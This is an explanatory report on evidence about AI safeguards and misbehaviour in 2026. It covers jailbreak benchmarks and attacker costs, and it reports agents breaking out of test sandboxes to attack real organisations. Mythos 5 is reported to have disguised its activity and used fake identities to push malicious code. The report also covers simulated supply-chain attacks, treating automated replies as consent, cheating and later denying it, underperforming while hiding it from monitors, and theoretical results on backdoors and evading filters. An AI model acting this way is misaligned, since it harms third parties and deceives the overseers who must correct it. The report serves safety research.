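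*Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, describes the Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index combines five tests into a score that rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on the refusals. One of the tests applies common attack techniques, but the index leaves more sophisticated attacks for later versions. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. Closed models are tested through their developers' own services, and open-weight models are tested without any classifiers. This is realistic, but it means that the index compares whole systems with bare models.

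### Covert auditors and public competitions

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and got around the safeguards of all four with common techniques. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, reports that two of them produced information for building and detonating a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced information for attacking the electrical grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours to develop. In every case the safeguards reacted before GAO got around them, for example by refusing, deleting information or suspending the account. GAO checked that the plans were feasible through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

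GAO's tests are closer to real misuse than a benchmark, because the testers wanted a complete plan and kept trying after the first refusal. But the tests are of little use for comparing companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of the two scenarios and reported the results under letters instead of names.

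It is also hard to judge how much the platforms added. GAO says the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The time saved would be easier to judge if a second team had worked on the same plans with only a search engine.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often individual attempts to misuse 54 models in chemistry and biology succeed. In biology, an attempt succeeds 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. In chemistry, the rates are 1.4% and 5.7%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 24 biology attempts against Astra, or about 11 against Neon, for an even chance of at least one success.

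Gray Swan collects attacks for its tests through public competitions with prizes. In its late November competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against anonymous models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The attackers differed widely in skill. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. The success rate also varied widely by model, from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

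### How one model can both pass and fail

GPT-5.5 offers the clearest comparison because two groups tested it. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, while AISI found one within hours. The most likely reason is that FAR.AI used a fixed list of attacks and moved on when they failed, whereas AISI's experts could study the model and try something new. The same explanation fits GPT-5.6 Sol. A universal jailbreak has elicited help with cyberattacks from that model, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and helped lead its leaderboard.

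Tests also define success differently. FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak is 54 of the 72 requests in a domain, so its leaderboard would not count an attack that works on 50, while a count of successful attempts would show all 50. GAO needed only one good plan from each platform. A model can therefore show no universal jailbreak on FAR.AI's test and still give an attacker what he wants.

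Some older studies used a much looser test and counted any answer that opened with an agreeable phrase as a jailbreak. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains that this no longer works because OpenAI now trains its models to give a safe partial answer where they can. For example, a person who asks how to build explosives may get a polite reply listing licensed pyrotechnicians, which the older test would count as a jailbreak but FAR.AI's checklist would not.

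The tests also covered different harms and model versions. Timm and colleagues say that developers have put the most effort into safeguards against bioweapons and hacking, which would not cover a plan to damage the power grid with firearms. GAO also finished its tests before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, so its success against Claude and ChatGPT in the spring is compatible with FAR.AI's failure against the newer models that summer.

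### What a severity scale would settle

These tests count different things, so a headline about a new jailbreak is a poor guide to how serious it is. The Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that it rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how broad it is and how easy it is to deploy. He compares it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Anthropic had already published an early draft of its own scale when it redeployed Fable 5. It had worked on the draft with the organisations that use its Mythos models to secure their software. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a security problem nobody will ever fully solve needs a standard way to describe severity, so that organisations can decide what to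 deal with first.

Such a scale would have been useful in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over what AI Frontiers calls an alleged narrow jailbreak for hacking. Officials and Anthropic could at least have debated the same three ratings. A narrow jailbreak, for example, would score low on scope even if it was easy to use. GAO's bomb plans might score low on capability because the information was already available, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give the weeks saved.

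The scale would establish how severe a known jailbreak is, but a regulator could not use it to determine how many others exist, how soon somebody will find them or what total risk is acceptable. Two products could each have one severe jailbreak on record, the first because experts had searched for months and found nothing else, and the second because nobody had looked further.

### Is it enough to make an attack expensive?

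Developers and testers often reply that safeguards need not be perfect, because many attackers will give up if a safeguard takes enough time and money to defeat. CybersecAsia reports that NIST advises companies to put continuous testing, updates and resilience ahead of perfect prevention. Gleave was pessimistic about defence until recently, but The Cognitive Revolution now describes him as relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse.

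An attacker who does not care which model helps him can simply pick the cheapest one to break. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the costs of breaking each product that is capable enough for his purpose, he pays

min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

FAR.AI estimates that breaking Grok's safeguards against hacking would cost an attacker $206, the lowest of its four estimates for hacking. If Anthropic made Fable ten times harder to break, the attacker could still use Grok for $206. If Grok's developer caught up with Anthropic, the attacker could use Gemini for $581. If Google caught up as well, the attacker could turn to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past that model's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every domain.

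Strong safeguards therefore matter most for abilities that poorly defended models do not yet have, and AISI bases its case for safeguards on this point. The cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, so it becomes harder to ensure that everyone who has such a model protects it. But good safeguards on the leading models delay criminals from using the ability cheaply. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the new ability themselves and governments can prepare.

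Safeguards on closed models may delay misuse only briefly. According to AISI's report, open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, and people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals. In six months, software companies can use a strong model to find and fix many flaws. That time is much less useful against a new pathogen, because a vaccine usually takes longer to develop, test and distribute.

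How hard safeguards are to defeat also depends on the attacker. Three-quarters of the participants in Gray Swan's November competition never succeeded, so safeguards probably stop many people with little skill or patience. But a government or a well-funded group could easily afford $14,200 or a few days of an expert's time. An expert who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it, and then everyone else only has to apply it. In AISI's first biology test, the tester needed only 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public.

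Making jailbreaks hard to find protects people only if the developer learns of a jailbreak and fixes it before it spreads. AI Frontiers argues that companies need better channels for outside researchers to report what they find. If the developer of a hosted model fixes a jailbreak quickly, the next attacker has to find a new one. But AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot patch the copies that other people already have.

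Making safeguards harder to defeat works well against harms that people can repair, such as most fraud, where stopping nine attackers in ten prevents most of the damage. It works less well against a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because the one attacker who gets through may have the money and skill to use it.

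## How well do the techniques govern what a model does on its own?

A model can do harm without anyone attacking its safeguards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests of their hacking skills. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also cites a press report that a Meta model hacked another company. In all these cases, the testers had only asked the model to complete an exercise.

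### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) counts the hack among the year's "sandbox breakouts", or escapes from a closed test environment. The agent also got into four other public services during the same test, according to Jungco's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) traces the incident to very difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises.

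Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. This is a fair excuse for the model, but it is still worrying, because an agent that is misinformed about its surroundings can do as much damage as one that ignores accurate information.

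In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code that Mythos 5 had submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. It also sent files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code.

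OpenAI says that the task instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. The instructions did not tell the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone. AISI, a government institute that specialises in dangerous AI behaviour, says that such an instruction had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. AISI had relied on that training to supply an obvious limit, but the training failed to do so in a fifth of Mythos 5's runs.

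Most of the changes that followed were to the models' surroundings. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding monitoring during tests, and reviewing its test design. OpenAI imposed strict controls on training and testing. It now encrypts the weights of its most capable models, monitors every internal task in which those models use tools, and requires the models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them. It also paused internal work that did not yet comply.

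Anthropic's main published response was to search far more of its records. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found nothing else as serious.

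### Did the models think it was real?

In August, AISI could not tell whether Mythos 5 had interpreted its targets as characters in an exercise, so its researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and tested the model again.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The second finding considerably weakens the innocent explanation that the model didn't know its attacks would cause harm. The researchers saw similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

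They recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because otherwise a model's statement that none of it is real could excuse almost anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a separate investigation, published the same day. Both groups judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about why newer models did better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test.

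### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI also built a safer version of the exercise and used it to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026. Other language models simulated the network, the websites and the people, so nothing Astra did could affect the real world. As in July, AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. The results therefore show what the model attempts without those classifiers, and probably overstate what the version available to customers could carry out.

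In 29.2% of runs in UK AISI simulations, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra typically chose an outside project, wrote the malicious code and invented people to submit it. In some runs it argued against reviewers who had correctly spotted the problem.

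AISI then stated the limits more plainly, telling the model that anything not listed was out of scope. On the ten scenarios most likely to cause trouble, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). OpenAI's system card, published three and a half weeks earlier, reports lower figures from AISI's testing, with attacks in 60 of 499 runs without an explicit rule about internet access and 2 of 500 with one. In both sets of figures, a sentence or two of instruction reduced the attack rate by at least five-sixths.

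That remedy is easy and effective for an operator who knows what to forbid. But someone has to think of the forbidden action beforehand, and AISI's staff had not done so in July. In a sample of the runs most prone to attacks, Astra considered the scope of the task every time and often went beyond it anyway.

Astra also asked for permission in 81% of runs. The only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as consent, even after noting that no human had written it. Many companies run agents overnight with nobody available to answer, so requests for approval could realistically fail this way.

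### Cheating on ordinary work

Cheating is a milder and more common form of unsanctioned conduct than supply-chain attacks, so testers can measure it more precisely. In July 2026 AISI published results for five models on its hacking exercises, with 475 runs each. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did so. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

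Those figures show little sign of steady improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in about 60 of its runs and the older GPT-5.5 in about 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Gray Swan measures cheating on more ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios and 20 models, and its December 2026 results vary widely by model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The Chinese financial site East Money, reporting on the same tests, gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs. A buyer therefore can't predict much about a model's behavior from which company made it.

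The spread is also evidence that developers can reduce cheating. If cheating were an unavoidable result of current training methods, no model would score below 1%. Still, a rate of 0.8% is not negligible. If it held in daily work and the tasks were independent, an agent doing a hundred tasks in a day would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once that day.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

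Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need the training to generalise, meaning that a model taught to behave well in some situations also behaves well in others. Research from 2026 offers some encouragement on this, but also clear reason for caution.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports encouraging results from Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models. After the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

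The researchers also tried training the model directly on cases like those in the test. Its test score improved, but its results on separate audits did not. This is the most useful finding of the group for anyone reading a developer's safety report. A better score may mean that the model behaves better in general, or only that the developer trained it on something close to the test, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

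Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues studied a narrower problem in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. If this also works on frontier models, developers could fix known faults quickly and cheaply. However, each of the ten failures already had a measure that the agents could try to improve, and not every failure has one. Before July 2026, for example, nobody had a measure for how often a model invents people to get malicious code approved.

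In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying the opposite, which makes the admission more credible. It also fits with *Teaching Claude Why*, where one kind of training carried over and another did not. Developers have found some methods that generalise, but they can't yet rely on training to do so.

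### The case that developers have little control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, draws a much stronger conclusion. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* argues that because a model learns its behaviour in training, developers can only patch its faults by trial and error. Its main example is Grok, which was instructed in 2025 not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and went on to call itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk, who runs the company that makes Grok, tried changing the instructions and complained that the problem lay in the model itself.

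MIRI argues that a friendly manner is poor evidence of what a model will do. A jailbreak can make a model behave differently, and some chatbots have encouraged users' delusions. In artificial tests from 2025, models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. MIRI says such scheming increases as models become more capable. Models can also tell when someone is testing them, so developers may lose the ability to detect it. MIRI treats all this as an early sign that today's methods will fail on superintelligent AI, and quotes OpenAI's 2023 admission that it had no solution for controlling such a system.

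Most of these examples date from 2024 and 2025, and some are outdated. Getting past the best-defended models now takes more than "just a few words". The claim that misconduct grows with capability also does not hold in general, since Gray Swan measured its lowest cheating rate in one of OpenAI's newest and strongest models and its highest in a model from Google's cheaper line.

In 2024, OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise in which the target server had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the software hosting the test and used it to get the answer. The incidents of 2026 followed much the same pattern, in which a model given a hard or broken exercise went after whatever else it could reach. Developers had almost two years' notice of this behaviour before it recurred in more capable models that could reach real companies.

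The evidence is against MIRI's claim if "very limited ability" means that developers cannot make a known fault much rarer. But the summer's incidents and Lindsey's assessment support the claim if the phrase means that developers cannot predict which fault will appear next, or how far a fix will spread. The figures cannot settle the claim about superintelligence, because no one has such a system to test.

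### Are the rates falling?

OpenAI answers such criticism by saying that its newer models misbehave less. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the first six tests, the outside testing group Apollo Research ran the seventh, and AISI ran the last.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
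| Worked around a warning or access error in workplace tasks | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits target planted in a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in office work, with the usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a flag for serious misconduct in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
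| Falsified data in a research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Seven of the eight rates fell, most by a lot. OpenAI built the planted-target test after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not create training exercises to match the test. It had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so Astra's clean result is some evidence that the effect of those penalties carried over to this test.

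The last row is hard to reconcile with that result. In both tests the model faced a difficult hacking exercise and could take a forbidden shortcut. Astra never attacked the target that OpenAI had planted inside the exercise, but in AISI's test it attacked outside software projects more than four times as often as Sol did. Its training may have covered the first kind of shortcut better than the second. Astra is also a stronger hacker, so it may finish attacks that Sol would have abandoned, and it may have acted differently because it noticed the simulation. A regulator who saw only OpenAI's tests would have concluded that this kind of misconduct had nearly vanished, while AISI's tests alone would have suggested that it was getting worse.

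Apollo also cautions that the low rates it found for Astra are not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often mentioned that it was being tested.

The coding figures come closest to everyday use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next step. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

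Some of the fall in recorded misconduct may also come from misconduct that went undetected. OpenAI identified misconduct by having a monitor judge the model's written reasoning, and it reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Undetected misconduct is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since actions such as deleting someone's data are visible without the reasoning.

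### Does monitoring catch the rest?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and presents monitoring as an additional layer. The company now monitors all of Astra's tool use, for customers as well as staff. Its tests suggest that for many kinds of severe misconduct, a monitor could recognise the most destructive actions, such as creating false identities and uploading malicious code, without reading the model's reasoning.

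However, detecting a model's activity quickly matters as much as being able to see it. Mythos 5's activity at AISI began on 25 July, but the institute didn't notice it until 28 July, when general security software picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped everything within about an hour. Monitoring the exercise as it ran might have avoided most of the three-day delay. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Muncaster's publication that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

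Monitoring is much weaker against a model that quietly does less than it could. Poor work by a model that is holding back looks the same as poor work by one that lacks the skill, unless the model's reasoning reveals the difference. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it said the model could hide deliberate underperformance from its monitors, but it based this largely on tests that told the model to try. AISI's pre-release test had found no unprompted sabotage of safety research. In November, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks inside the company and that the monitors had mostly missed it.

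More broadly, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Underperformance of this kind can do harm, though it sounds less serious than a supply-chain attack. If a company uses a model to red-team its next product and the model holds back, the product will seem safer than it is, and the test results won't show the problem.

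## Could any technique come with a guarantee?

Tests can only catch faults on the inputs that somebody tries. A mathematical proof could cover every input, so a developer would ideally prove that a safeguard works. But the best-known theorems on the subject establish that some safeguards must fail on some input. How much these theorems matter for real products depends on their assumptions.

### Rare behaviour and the prompt that brings it out

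Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will still bring it out. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone types a prompt. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The proof assumes that the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two components write measurably different text, with β as the minimum difference per sentence. Some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small margin ε, and the number of sentences it needs is

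(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

This result is worrying because the length of the prompt an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad behaviour becomes rarer. Suppose the bad component has a weight of one in 66 million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, which is within the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. By the formula, the attacker would need just over four sentences. If further training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would still need fewer than six. Generating 100 answers and showing only the best-behaved one would add less than one sentence to the prompt required. Standing instructions to behave well help more, since the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to their length.

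A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so nearly every behaviour is possible, even if rare. But the theorem also requires the bad behaviour to form a separate component, and nobody knows how to extract one from a real model. Wolf and colleagues trained a second model to stand in for it. In their test, Llama 2 13B began to behave badly after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted.

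The behaviours they tested were a disagreeable manner and hostility to immigration, neither of which requires expertise. Correct instructions for growing a virus require knowledge that the model may lack, especially if the developer deleted it from the training data. The theorem also covers only the model itself, not safeguards around it such as a classifier that reads the prompt or staff who close accounts.

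*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concerns a different limit, the best result that any alignment method could get from a given base model and reward. A developer could use this limit to judge whether better training is worth attempting, but it does not bound how badly the model could behave when given the worst prompt.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Developers add classifiers to catch what training misses. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filtering prompts cannot always work. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two kinds apart. The filter in the theorem has no access to the model's internals while it runs. The proof also assumes that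 time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computing to solve.

The theorem shows that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have often come before real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show how often real models have the weakness.

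They also proved a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, which holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. For this proof, they chose the definition of harm as well as the model. The result is therefore most relevant to harm that is hard to recognise, such as their example of a business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of client.

For current products, Ball and colleagues go too far when they conclude that external filters cannot make an AI system safe and that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. The newest version of Anthropic's classifiers includes a probe that reads the main model's activations, so the theorem about prompt filters does not cover it and, if anything, supports that design. A developer could also use a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then have to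 make the filter trustworthy too, and might as well use it in place of the model. But a filter that can only answer yes or no has far fewer ways to do harm than an agent with internet access.

### A flaw that inspection cannot find

A dishonest developer could plant a flaw in a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model to decide on loans. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by making a tiny change to the application.

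If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can hide such a backdoor in any model of this kind. Even if the bank compared the model with a version without the backdoor, it could not find an application on which their decisions differ. If the bank can also inspect the weights and the training data, the backdoor has been proven undetectable only for a few simple training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer. Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, under which finding the backdoor would take an impossible amount of computing.

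The result from Goldwasser and colleagues means that a regulator cannot rule out a planted flaw by testing alone. For those simple training methods, any fast check that certified honestly trained networks as robust would also certify the rigged ones. The paper did not show that honest training produces such flaws, or that a backdoor in a frontier language model could survive full inspection.

The bank could try to disable a backdoor without finding it, for instance by adding random noise to every application. This works only if the bank knows the rough size of the change that triggers the backdoor, and a company that knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it.

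### Existence and cost

A safeguard could be safe even if some prompts defeat it, provided those prompts were rare enough and attackers had no better method than guessing. Encrypted messages are safe in this way. Every encrypted message has a key that opens it, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

Attackers usually have a better method than guessing, because a model's answers can show that they are getting closer, while a wrong key reveals nothing. The theorems do not establish how much that helps against a real product. Wolf and colleagues come closest to showing this, since they produced working prompts, but they used a published model that they could copy and retrain. Ball and colleagues' harmful prompts take little computation to make, but only for a model built to obey them.

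Nobody has proved the opposite either, that breaking a frontier model's safeguards must always take a lot of effort. Cryptographers cannot prove this for most of their systems, but they can point to decades of failed public attacks on the underlying mathematical problems. AI developers have a much shorter record, and the effort testers have needed so far can fall as soon as somebody finds a better method.

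### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written requirement for every input the requirement covers, with a computer checking each step. For a network f that classifies images, a common requirement is that small changes to a picture x do not change its label:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest change the proof covers, measured for example in pixel brightness. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned web reference from Delegation Risk Framework, reports that such methods can handle networks of up to about a million neurons, and only in specialised cases. That figure is a rough guide at best, but frontier language models are certainly far larger.

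A larger obstacle is that nobody knows what to prove. It would be wrong to prove that small changes to a request never change the answer, because removing the word "not" is a small change that may well change the right answer. Proving that a model never helps anyone build a weapon would require a mathematical definition of help.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggested extracting what a network has learned and proving things about that instead. In his example, an automated tool produced a Python program equivalent to a network that had learned to add numbers. His team then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. He calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact definition and can be done by a short program, but there is no sign yet of a short program for deciding which biology questions are dangerous.

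### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts around the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Suppose an AI sets the valves in a chemical plant, and the specification requires a tank to stay below 50 degrees. The verifier would allow only settings for which it could prove, from the world model, that the tank stays below 50 degrees.

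The guarantee can be a limit on probability. For example, the verifier might prove that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. A weaker version gives an estimate that is certain to approach a valid limit on that chance as the computer runs for longer, though nobody knows how close the estimate is when the computer stops.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proof covered bugs in the code, not whether the landing would succeed. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes around 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

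Biology is harder still. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the biology that some proposals require to a thousand years of progress.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a world model can be useful without being exact. A model that predicts only that the tank will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting its exact temperature. A monitor can compare the plant's readings with the model and hand control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. The guarantee can also cover only a short period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down.

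This is a good answer for a chemical plant, where a few measurable quantities determine the danger. It may also work for some narrow biological tasks, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. It is much less convincing for a chatbot, because the harm depends on what readers do with the chatbot's replies. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a suitably cautious model of human psychology. If the world model were based on the worst case for every reader, the system would block replies to most virology questions.

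### What Anthropic proved about 123 libraries

Proofs about ordinary software have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. By comparison, verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took experts 20 person-years. The project with Theorem took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

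The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. The team turned these tests into formal requirements that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. No person could review that much, but no one has to, because the checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, as Kleppmann explained in *Prediction* (2025). If a model makes a mistake, it only has to try again. Dickson doubted in 2024 that AI would help with verification soon enough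 to matter. He was too pessimistic about software, though Claude's proofs don't solve the problem he raised of modelling the physical world.

The guarantee covers only 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed in data, and assumes a simplified computer that runs one thread at a time. The libraries can still have other bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a proof covers only its own model and specification, and that writing these is now the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this service, but Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that verified systems can still have bugs. Claude could start from existing tests that defined a crash, but no comparable tests define a harmless answer.

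Such proofs could still strengthen the software around a model. To rule out bugs like the one in Anthropic's 2025 exercise, a developer could write a precise rule that no token reaches the user after the output classifier flags an answer, then prove that the code always follows it. The classifier could still misjudge the answer. Another proof could show that a test environment connects only to approved addresses, as long as it covered the configuration files where such mistakes often occur. For either proof, the company would need separate evidence that it was running the verified code.

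### What other industries demand

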